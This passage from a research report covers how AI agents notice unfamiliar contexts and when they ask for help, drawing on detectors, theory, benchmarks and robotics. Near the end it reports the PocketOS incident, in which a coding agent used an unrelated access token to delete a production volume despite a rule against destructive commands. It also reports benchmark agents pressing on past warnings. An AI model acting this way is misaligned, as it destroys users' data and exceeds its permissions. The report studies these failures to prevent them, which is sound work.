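DEEDEE, which Aljaafari and colleagues published in October 2025, is a detector that works without a dynamics model. For each measurement, it computes two numbers from the last ten steps: the average, and how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. The similarity is s · exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and s and σ are constants. The average responds to a shift in level, and the similarity to a change in the short-term pattern. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, then scores each pair. DEEDEE simplifies an earlier detector, DEXTER, which computes 794 features. Training DEEDEE took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

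In 24 tests with noise that was correlated over time, DEEDEE did at least as well as DEXTER in 17 and better than PEDM in 23. PEDM did much better than DEEDEE when the researchers severely altered the actions of a simulated reaching arm or the forces on it, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 in four tests, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. So DEEDEE can detect strange readings with little compute, but an agent that needs to notice strange responses to its actions still benefits from a dynamics model.

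These tests compared steps before and after the fault in the same run, the design that had inflated the Lyapunov detector's results. Mittag and colleagues did not include DEEDEE in their comparison, so how much this affected it is unknown. Eight of the fifteen detectors they compared, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to find faults in normal runs when tested this way, but DEXTER did not.

### When most alarms are false

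A detector with good error rates can still raise mostly false alarms when new cases are rare. Suppose one case in 200 is new to the agent, and the detector catches 95 per cent of new cases with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Out of 20,000 cases, 100 are new and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms for 1,990 of the 19,900 familiar cases, so only 95 of its 2,085 alarms (4.6 per cent) are right. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common new cases are. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.5 per cent.

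Such a detector can still be useful before a consequential action. Suppose asking a person has a loss of 1 and going ahead in a new context has a loss of 1,000. Over the 20,000 cases, an agent that never asks loses 100,000, and one that always asks loses 20,000. An agent that asks only after an alarm loses 2,085 for the questions and 5,000 for the five new cases it misses, or 7,085 in total. This assumes that people answer the two-thousandth question as carefully as the first, but Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead operators to ignore the detector.

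Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce false alarms. If the two made errors independently and at the same rates, they would together catch 90 of the 100 new cases and raise only 199 false alarms, so about 31 per cent of alarms would be correct. In practice, two detectors that use the same observations are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Another way is to control the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal scores can control this rate even though all the cases share one calibration set. The method tests cases in batches, so it suits an engineer reviewing a day's sessions better than an agent about to run a single command.

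### New contexts that look familiar

Some new contexts give no sign of being new until the agent takes the consequential action. Suppose a company sets up a test copy, and every deletion made on it is repeated in the customer archive at a second site. Its name, contents and query results are the same as those of an ordinary test copy, so the agent can't tell the two apart by running queries. A detector that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary sessions will also raise an alarm in 5 per cent of these, and no other score or threshold can separate the two kinds of session better. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't help either, because the agent has deleted tables on test copies many times and its models all predict the usual result.

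The closest experiment used a lander whose movements changed only when the main engine fired. PEDM had the best AUROC for this fault, but it never raised an alarm before the end of a run. The lander fires its engine repeatedly, so evidence can build up, whereas the coding agent needs to delete the tables only once. An alarm immediately after the deletion would be too late to save the archive.

To notice such a context in time, the agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as the configuration that lists where the database sends its changes. It could also create a scratch table, delete it and check whether the deletion appears in the second site's log. This test works only if the second site treats a scratch table like any other table and the agent knows that the second site exists.

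## What should an agent do when no known context fits?

Suppose the coding agent has noticed that the restored backup is neither an ordinary test copy nor production. It has still been asked to reset the database, but its estimates of the harm a reset could do come from contexts that don't apply. Its options, roughly in order of how much each commits it, are to keep observing, take only reversible steps, switch to a cautious policy, ask a person, stop, or learn the new context and add it to its library. It can also combine them, for example by asking a question and doing reversible work until the answer arrives.

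### What each response needs, and how it fails

The agent can keep observing only if it has time and there is still something informative to observe. It should look for what makes this database different from the three it knows, such as who created the server and when. Waiting is a poor choice if the situation is getting worse, as when a disk is filling up. A heavy query can also slow down a busy server.

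An agent that takes only reversible steps has to know that it can undo them in the current context, not just in the contexts it remembers. Renaming a database table is easy to reverse, but if a billing program looks for the table in the meantime, changing the name back won't recover the failed payments. Before relying on a backup it has just made, the agent should check that it can restore the data from it.

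Engineers prepare a fallback policy in advance to be acceptable in a wide range of conditions, such as read-only access for a coding agent or low speed for a robot. It fails where caution is the wrong response. For example, driving at walking pace, which is safe in a car park, is dangerous on a motorway.

Asking requires a person who is available, knows more than the agent and reads the question. It fails if the answer comes too late or is wrong, or if the agent never realises that it should ask.

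An agent needs a safe point at which to stop. If it halts a migration after moving half the customers' records, neither server has the full set, and a car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a crash. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an AI travel agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several language models cancelled the flight before discovering that the rebooking could not go ahead, which left the user with no flight. The agent should have checked that it could rebook before cancelling. In a long task, an agent should know in advance where it can safely stop.

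Learning the new context commits the agent more than any other response, because it requires experience, which the agent usually gets by acting. It is a bad first response when a single wrong action could destroy a colleague's findings.

### Learning which states have no way back

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a state is reversible if the agent can get from it back to where it started. Agents rarely have a list of the irreversible states. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that trained simulated robots to predict them. The method, PAINT, gives any action that leads to an irreversible state a lower value than any the robot can get from the task, so the robot learns to avoid it. PAINT also trains a classifier to estimate whether the current state is reversible. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot asks a person to reset it.

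The classifier learns from labels that the person supplies at each reset. The person doesn't need to label every state, which would take far too long, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. They can find the first irreversible state by repeatedly halving the range of steps left to search, which takes only about 17 labels for a run of 100,000 steps.

The robots had to put a mug in its place without pushing it out of reach, insert a peg without dropping it off the table, cross a maze with trenches, and run without flipping over. In 3 million steps of training, PAINT needed 80 resets for the mug and 124 for the peg. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. In the maze, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

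PAINT asks for help only when it judges that it is already stuck. It learns to avoid irreversible states by entering some of them. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a reset puts everything back, but a coding agent can't be allowed to learn about deletion by deleting customers' records. PAINT's classifier was also overcautious in the maze, where it marked everything away from the route to the goal as a trap, including places the robot could leave. That did no harm there because the robot had only one goal.

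### Why an agent may have to keep asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that can learn from a mentor instead of from its own catastrophes, meaning harms that nobody can repair. At each step, the agent receives an input x and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at this step, given that none has happened so far. The agent never observes these payoffs, since in practice one learns only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

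The agent has to get through every step, so the payoffs multiply:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

If an agent's payoff, meaning its chance of avoiding catastrophe, is 0.999 at each step, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 0.37 over 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 steps. The total risk therefore has to become small, not just the average risk per step. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

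The mentor's advice is useful only if it carries over to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that it does, and call this local generalization:

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here πᵐ is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. If the agent faces x but does what the mentor would do at x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks too rarely will almost certainly fail on some problems. Plaut and colleagues take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divide that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and the agent can't work out which is safe in one section from what it knows about another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has advice about at most a tenth of the sections.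 It must guess in the others, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about 1 chance in 77,000 of avoiding a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The same construction works against any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. With more sections than the agent has questions but fewer than it has steps, the worst-case regret tends to 1 as the run gets longer.

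Real mentors usually follow a pattern, unlike the mentor in this example. Suppose the mentor allows a reset whenever a database is smaller than some fixed size. The agent then has only one number to learn, and every answer rules out part of the range. Such a class of policies has a finite VC dimension, which means its policies can label only a limited number of inputs in every possible combination. With two databases, for instance, no size limit allows resetting the larger but forbids resetting the smaller.

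If the agent knows a class of this kind that contains the mentor's policy, and the inputs aren't too concentrated in one place, both the regret and the rate of asking tend to zero as the run gets longer. Under a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, this holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The algorithm has two parts. In the first, the agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes. In the second, the agent asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input at which the mentor chose the proposed action. This limits how bad any one mistake can be, since even a rare mistake could otherwise be fatal.

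### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the argument to MDPs in which the agent must also earn reward, cannot return from some states, and is never reset. An agent that can neither ask for help nor rely on prior knowledge may have to gamble on its first action, as in the trap that Chen, Hu and colleagues described.

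Plaut and colleagues also define regret differently. They compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who started in the same place and may have reached much better states. Some earlier work judged an agent only on the states it reached, so an agent stuck with low reward would count as doing as well as possible from then on.

They then show that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its regret for catastrophe is at most R, its regret for reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) · R. Roughly, R limits how far the agent's actions can shift it towards states worse than the mentor's, and being in a worse state reduces its reward by at most 1 per step. Since R tends to zero, the average loss per step does too. The rate at which the agent asks for help also tends to zero.

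Much of this argument depends on local generalization. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot should mean similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would break the assumption, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, but it needs a reliable measure of how far the current case is from the nearest one on which it has advice. If the coding agent measured distance by server name alone, the restored backup would seem close to the test copy, and the agent would reset the database without asking.

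Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to ask the mentor very often when inputs have many dimensions. Up to constants, the bound on how often it asks falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound requires a run 16 times as long in one dimension and about 4 million times as long in ten. Because regret is measured relative to the mentor, the guarantee is only as good as the mentor's answers.

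### Do language models stop and ask?

Language models often continue with a task unless they are told when to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and risky tools, such as bank transfers and smart locks. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they could not rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. With the stricter instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet improved most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and quit 72 per cent of the tasks, while the smallest Llama model never quit.

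The small loss of helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers chose the tasks for their risks, and most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so quitting could not lower their scores much. In ordinary work, an agent can rarely rule out every bad consequence, so the same instruction might stop it constantly.

AgentAbstain tests both for acting when an agent should not and for refusing when it should act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, the newest from the first half of 2026, scored 59.5 per cent. On average, the models were right on 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act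 and 59.1 per cent of those where they should not.

The hardest category was conflicting evidence, with an average score of 28 per cent. The restored backup is closest to this category because its name and contents point to different contexts. In 74 per cent of the failures that depended on something the agent found out during the task, the warning had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent went ahead anyway, so better detection would not have prevented them.

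An agent that knows something is missing must also work out what to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or blurred three to five necessary facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Four leading models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide what to ask. Most gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61 per cent of the missing facts when it could explore the database and 11 per cent when it could only read the instructions. So an agent should usually do any harmless exploration before it asks. Asking good questions also seems trainable, since reinforcement learning improved both the questions and the success rate of a model with 32 billion parameters.

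A model's account of what it would do is a poor guide to its actions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models to judge proposed actions, then gave them the same situations as tasks. In one pair of scenarios, the agent either moves a file to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. In their judgements, the models chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, though some pairs differed in more than reversibility. But all ten asked before acting less often when they had to carry out the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose judgements agreed best with those of human annotators, chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of judgements and 4.2 per cent of tasks. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways.

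Explicit rules worked much better. When a written policy determined whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97 per cent of the time. A company could, for example, tell its agent to ask before changing any server that isn't on a given list. The agent would then check the list instead of making a vague judgement about whether the server is unfamiliar, although the list has to be up to date.

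### When people approve without reading

A common objection is that frequent questions train people to click "yes" without reading. Asking would then cause delay without protecting anything, and the guarantees of Plaut and colleagues would lose their value because the mentor would no longer be paying attention. The experiments above can't show how quickly this happens. In HiL-Bench, for example, the human was played by a language model, which doesn't get tired as a person would.

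DelegationBench shows what happens when approval is automatic, because its simulated user answered every question with "yes, go ahead". The agents went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. They went ahead in 65 per cent of cases when the question offered an alternative, but in only a third when it was about timing, because "yes" didn't answer the question. It may therefore help to ask questions that need more than a "yes", such as "Which team still uses this server?", because they are harder to answer automatically than "May I reset this database?"

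The other remedy is to ask less often without missing the important cases. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes a learned rule for when an agent should call for support. In four applications with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule limited missed requests and led to far fewer unnecessary ones than letting the model decide for itself. HiL-Bench penalises needless questions, so an agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five missing facts scores only 14.5 per cent.

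Many agents may also send their questions to the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this case and lets an agent keep searching after it has asked, so that it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In this model, giving agents more work that they can do without the answer can make them ask sooner and increase the demand on the person's attention.

### When to add the context to the library

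If the agent is likely to meet the new context again, storing it means the agent won't have to work out how to handle it a second time. The version of Bayesian Policy Reuse by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind AgentAbstain) adds a context to its library whenever low average returns have made the agent learn a new policy. Compared with a fixed library, the growing one improved the return from −895 to −40 in the navigation task and from 344 to 1,348 for a simulated humanoid. The lunar lander hardly improved, from −33 to −25, so adding a context doesn't guarantee a good policy for it.

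This rule gives some protection against near-duplicates. If the policy for test copies also works on a new test copy, returns stay high and the agent stores nothing. Storing every unfamiliar-looking server would soon fill the library with almost identical entries, which would slow recognition and could distort the agent's belief about which context it is in. The method of Liu and colleagues starts with equal probabilities for all stored contexts. With one entry each for the test copy, staging and production, production starts at 1 in 3. After nine more test copies are stored, it starts at 1 in 12, although the agent works in production as often as before. Grouping contexts that call for the same policy, and basing each group's starting probability on how often it occurs, avoids this distortion.

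Low returns can also come from a temporary fault. If the agent works for a week with a broken network connection, it may store the fault as a context and later treat the same fault as normal. High returns can mislead it too. Suppose the agent resets the restored backup, sees no error and records the session as a success. By the time its colleague discovers the loss ten days later, the library will contain a context in which wiping such a server looks harmless, and the agent will match the next restored backup to that context without noticing the danger.

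With the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, an agent can't make a situation familiar just by acting in it, because an input counts as familiar only if it is close to one that the agent once found unfamiliar and asked the mentor about. A coding agent could similarly store a description of the restored backup at once, so that it recognises such a server next time, but wait to add a policy for changing the data until the colleague has confirmed which changes are safe.

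## What does robotics show about inferring context from recent experience?

A robot that learned to walk in a simulator enters a new context when it starts walking in the real world. Its motors may be weaker than in the simulator, its load may be heavier, the floor may be more slippery, and its commands may take effect a few milliseconds late. Nobody tells the robot about these differences, and some of them change while it is walking, for example when it steps onto a wet floor.

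This sim-to-real gap can make a policy that works in simulation fail on a real robot. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) used a simulator with fixed physical settings to train a policy for reaching a target with a robot arm. The policy succeeded every time in simulation but in only 19 per cent of trials on the real arm.

In robotics, the context is a set of continuous numbers, not an entry in a list. Engineers could approximate it with a list of discrete contexts, but the list would soon become too long. *Environment Probing Interaction Policies* (Zhou, Pinto and Gupta, 2019) varied eight physical parameters of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. With five values for each parameter, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 contexts, far too many to eliminate one at a time before the robot falls over. Roboticists instead train neural networks to infer from recent motion how the robot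 should act.

### Estimating the physical parameters

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, used two networks. An online system identification network φ estimates the physical parameters θ from h, the last few states and actions. A universal policy π then takes the estimate θ̂ as an input alongside the current state s:

θ̂ = φ(h),  a = π(s, θ̂)

Training takes place entirely in simulation:

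1. Draw random parameters, give the policy their true values, and train it by reinforcement learning until it works across the whole range.
2. Run this policy, record short stretches of motion, and train the estimator to predict the parameters behind each one.
3. Run the policy on the estimator's own guesses, record the motion with the true parameters, and train the estimator again. Repeat this a few times.

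Without the third step, the estimator would have been trained only on motion from a policy given the true parameters. Its first wrong estimate would make the robot move in a way not covered by that training, which would lead to a worse estimate. With this step, the system did almost as well as a policy given the true parameters.

The estimator needed only three time steps of history. In one test, a simulated hopper crossed a ten-metre stretch of track with different friction. The estimator detected the change, although friction had never changed during a training run. The hopper did better than one that assumed constant friction.

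Yu and colleagues also tested the system on swinging a pole upright when the pole's length and attached weight were far beyond the training range. The system did better with its own estimates of these values than with the true ones. The policy had not been trained on such large values, and they suggest that the estimator moved between values within the training range in a way that happened to work. The most useful estimate for choosing an action may therefore differ from the true value.

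### Identifying the dynamics implicitly

In this first design, engineers must decide which parameters to estimate, and they may leave out something important. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to avoid this by training a single network with a memory. The training used dynamics randomisation, which is domain randomisation applied to physical behaviour. In each episode, a simulated arm pushed a puck to a target under new random values for 95 parameters, including masses, friction and the height of the table. The delay between actions and the sensor noise also varied from step to step.

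The policy was a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at every step, in this case using the current state and the previous action. It was trained only to get the puck to the target, but it could do this better if its memory reflected how the arm and puck responded. This is implicit identification, whereas Yu and colleagues' network produces an explicit estimate.

On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials. A policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten trials, and a randomised policy without memory succeeded in 67 per cent of 12. Randomisation clearly helped, but chance could explain the difference between the randomised policies with and without memory.

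The researchers also tested which kinds of variation in training mattered. Success fell to 29 per cent when the delay was constant and to 25 per cent without sensor noise, but only to 64 per cent when the masses of the arm's parts were fixed. An engineer choosing which parameters to estimate might well have prioritised mass and overlooked delay.

### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, kept the separate estimator but replaced the physical parameters with a learned code. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation. The simulator describes each context of a four-legged robot with 17 numbers: the size and position of its load, the strength of its 12 motors, friction and the height of the ground. An encoder g compresses these into a code z of eight numbers, which the policy takes as an input:

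z = g(θ),  a = π(s, z)

The encoder and the policy train together on the same reward, so the code tends to keep what helps the robot walk. The real robot can't use the encoder because it doesn't know θ, so a third network learns to estimate the code from the last half second of motion. As in Yu and colleagues' method, this network trains on motion produced with its own imperfect estimates. On the robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the code updates about ten times a second.

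Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, with conditions that changed about once a second on average.

| What the policy receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The true code | 76.2% |
| A code estimated from recent motion | 73.5% |
| Nothing about the context, after training to be robust | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the 17 physical parameters | 56.5% |

Estimating all 17 parameters worked worse than ignoring them, while estimating the code worked nearly as well as knowing it. With plastic over its feet, the real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs. In one recorded run, the code changed when the robot began to slip. The robot soon recovered its normal rhythm, but the code stayed at its new value because the floor was still slippery.

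### Probing before the task

The robots described so far learn about their context while doing the task. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a separate policy to spend the first ten steps probing. They had two networks predict the next state in other recorded motion from the same context, and gave only one of them a summary of the probe. The more the summary improved the predictions, the higher the probing policy's reward. The policy thus learned to find actions that reveal the context, without a stored model of every context.

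In simulation, the hopper scored 1,303 after a probe, 1,143 when it used its ten most recent steps instead, and 1,474 when it was given the true parameters. The simulator returned the hopper to its starting position after each probe, and without this reset its score after probing fell to 1,193. In a second task, in which an arm struck a ball, probing without a reset was no better than a policy that did not distinguish between contexts. Much of the benefit of probing therefore depended on the reset.

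*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) presents a more recent method, which chooses exploratory motions for real legged robots that maximise Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine unknown parameters. It then uses the resulting data to correct the simulator.

### Why an inaccurate estimate can be enough

Valassakis, Ding and Johns compared these ideas on a real arm that had to reach for a target, push a puck and slide an object across a tilting plate. The explicit estimator of Yu and colleagues had an average error of 11 to 13 per cent of the parameter range, even in simulation. The probing method gave overlapping codes for three very different sets of parameters. Valassakis and colleagues point out that the problem cannot be fully solved, because different combinations of parameters can produce the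 same motion.

The policies still relied on these estimates. Replacing the probe's code with random noise cut success at reaching in simulation from 95 to 2 per cent. Noise also worsened performance in every other case except pushing with the explicit estimator. This doesn't show that the estimates were better than having none, since a policy trained to depend on an input can fail when that input becomes meaningless.

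On the real arm, both methods mostly failed. The probing method succeeded in 5 per cent of reaching trials, 38 per cent of pushing trials and no sliding trials. A simple policy with no memory, trained with random forces applied to the simulated arm, succeeded in 86, 81 and 14 per cent. The researchers deliberately limited the tuning for each task, and the explicit method had already failed at reaching and pushing in simulation. The results are therefore better evidence that these methods are hard to get working than that identification is useless.

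A policy needs to detect only the differences that affect what it should do. For example, a drone's upward acceleration depends on its thrust divided by its weight. If both double, the drone responds to the same commands in the same way, so a policy for hovering can ignore the change. But the heavier drone would do more damage in a crash, so a policy that decides whether to fly over a crowd would need to account for its weight. So a code learned for one task can leave out information that is essential for another.

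### System identification by in-context learning

In-context learning means that a trained network adapts to new examples in its input without changing its weights. In system identification, this can replace fitting a new model to each system. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) describes how one network, trained on many synthetic systems, can make predictions about a new system directly from its data.

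*Dynamics as Prompts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to correct a simulator between attempts at a task. Its system, CAPTURE, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. After each attempt, the transformer receives the simulator's settings, the robot's action, and what happened in simulation and in reality, then predicts better settings. The researchers trained it on examples of a randomised binary search, so it learned to search for better settings over several attempts.

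In one experiment, a robot had to lift a vegetable with a spatula by finding its balance point. After each attempt, it learned only whether the vegetable had tipped left, tipped right or stayed level. With celery, CAPTURE succeeded in none of ten first attempts, four of ten third attempts and seven of ten seventh attempts. With carrots and aubergines, it improved from three successes in ten to nine in ten. A policy trained with domain randomisation lifted the aubergine nine times out of ten on the first attempt, but almost never lifted the celery. Adapting can therefore be worse than using a fixed policy when the context is close to average.

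A network can also adapt without taking risky actions first. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026), a transformer adapted its control of unstable mechanical systems after observing them move with no torque applied. On unfamiliar systems, it overtook a recurrent network once it had 50 steps of observations.

### Recent results on real robots

The strongest recent systems train on a much wider range of contexts. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four propellers), then trained one recurrent network with only 2,084 parameters to imitate all of those policies. The network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms without further training. It also stabilised one when the researchers switched the network on while the drone was moving through the air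 at 4.5 metres per second. On one drone, it followed a figure of eight with an average error of 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained specifically for that drone.

Nobody trained the network to estimate anything, but a linear formula could predict a simulated drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory, explaining 95 per cent of the variation. An implicit estimate can sometimes be read, then, though here the researchers needed simulated drones with known ratios to find the formula.

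Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated legged and wheeled robots. The transformer can use up to about 18 seconds of experience, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall. When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then learned to walk on three legs within two or three seconds. After they removed its lower legs, it needed seven or eight seconds to adapt. A robot made to walk on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third.

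Work from 2026 has returned to explicit estimates. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a real four-legged robot adapted to a sudden 5 kg load and to restricted joints, but sometimes failed in extreme conditions. The researchers chose physical estimates over a learned code because people could inspect them during trials. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a robot estimated friction while pushing a box from smooth concrete onto turf and adjusted its force. A version that assumed average friction got stuck on the turf. *SplitAdapter* (2026), a method for humanoid robots that lift boxes, separates the effect of the load from other differences because they can get mixed up in a single code.

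Researchers disagree about how far such policies can go beyond their training. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) argues that they only select the best-fitting dynamics from the training range, because the policy itself never changes. LocoFormer's three-legged walking suggests that this claim is too strong, since its training included no three-legged robots. But RAPTOR's results fit the claim. Its training covered thrust-to-weight ratios only up to 5, and when it flew a simulated drone with a ratio of about 12, the drone stayed stable but made large errors in height. Capping the ratio at 5 removed these errors.

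A robot that has time to retrain can adapt more than one that only updates an estimate while it moves. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) updates only the part of the system that predicts how the robot will move, and keeps what the system learned about the goal. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a legged robot's policy to real conditions using a learned model of its dynamics. Retraining is slower, though, and requires the robot to collect real data safely.

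### From continuous contexts to a finite library

A coding agent with a library of three databases can use its history as evidence in the same way. But its routine queries reveal less about the context than a robot's steps do, so it is more likely to need a deliberate probe.

Chen, Hu and colleagues' theory of domain randomisation suggests that training on varied contexts should carry over too. Developers could train a coding agent in thousands of generated workspaces with different names, permissions and data. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also vary details that seem unimportant. If every server called "test" in training is disposable, the agent may learn to treat any server with that name as disposable.

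Smooth interpolation between contexts doesn't carry over from robotics to an AI agent's deployment. If a robot estimates friction at 0.5 when it is really 0.6, it will probably walk slightly less well, although Yu and colleagues found that a small change in a parameter sometimes called for a drastically different policy. But a database is either a test copy or production, and an agent that is unsure which it has can't choose an action halfway between deleting a table and keeping it.

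A coding agent needs a separate probability for each database it might be using, so that it can calculate the expected loss of a reset. Yu et al. and Kumar et al. instead train their estimators to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible values. If friction is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the best estimate by this measure is 0.5, although that value may be impossible. *Agent Probing Interaction Policies* (2019) is closer to what a coding agent needs. Its agent probes an opponent in a simulated environment to find out which of several types the opponent is, and the paper proposes that the agent stop probing once a classifier is confident enough. SPIRE is also closer, because it stores separate contexts and checks them with probes.

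The other difference is that a robot's early mistakes usually do little harm. CAPTURE can drop a piece of celery and try again, and LocoFormer can learn from a fall. Falls can damage a robot, though, which is partly why Kumar and colleagues designed their method to adapt within a fraction of a second. Valassakis and colleagues didn't run the full pushing trials with the explicit estimator because the policy was too dangerous. But a robot usually gets many small corrections before it does serious harm, while a coding agent can destroy the customers' records with its first reset.

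Training can even encourage such mistakes. LocoFormer's training rewards total performance over several attempts, so an early fall is worthwhile if it leads to better walking later. A coding agent trained this way, on databases that reset between attempts, could learn to delete the tables first to find out what happens. To discourage this, developers would have to make the loss of production data permanent within each training episode and penalise it by more than the agent could gain from the information.

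## How do software agents mistake one workspace for another, and what prevents it?

The coding agent in the database example is hypothetical, but in 2026 two developers reported losses much like the one it could cause. In both cases, the agent had access to live data and a single command caused the loss.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its production data on a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), the founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI agent deleted this volume on 24 April. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch, which it decided to fix by deleting a Railway volume. It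 searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a deletion request that identified the volume only by its ID. The volume held both the production data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab also says Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In the meantime PocketOS ran on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

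The volume ID was an arbitrary string that gave no hint of the context. The word "staging" in the task described where the agent was supposed to work, not which volume the ID belonged to. Looking up which environment and service used the volume would very probably have revealed the mistake.

The only evidence on whether the agent checked is its reply when Crane asked for an explanation. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This account is plausible, but it is weak evidence because a language model composes such an answer after the event, from the conversation and the question, and an angry question makes a confession more likely. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advised caution about details that came from the chatbot.

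A log of the agent's earlier commands would be better evidence, because any lookup would appear in it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an investigation of this kind after another agent emptied a database. The investigators ruled out the automated deployment system partly because a successful run would have left a filled-in table of past changes, and there was none. They concluded that the agent had inherited production credentials from a configuration file.

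If the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, it made a wrong match based on very little evidence. It also seems to have disregarded an instruction. It quoted a rule against unrequested destructive commands, and Crane says this was consistent with Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules. The rule was about git, the version-control tool, so its intent covered deleting a volume more clearly than its wording did.

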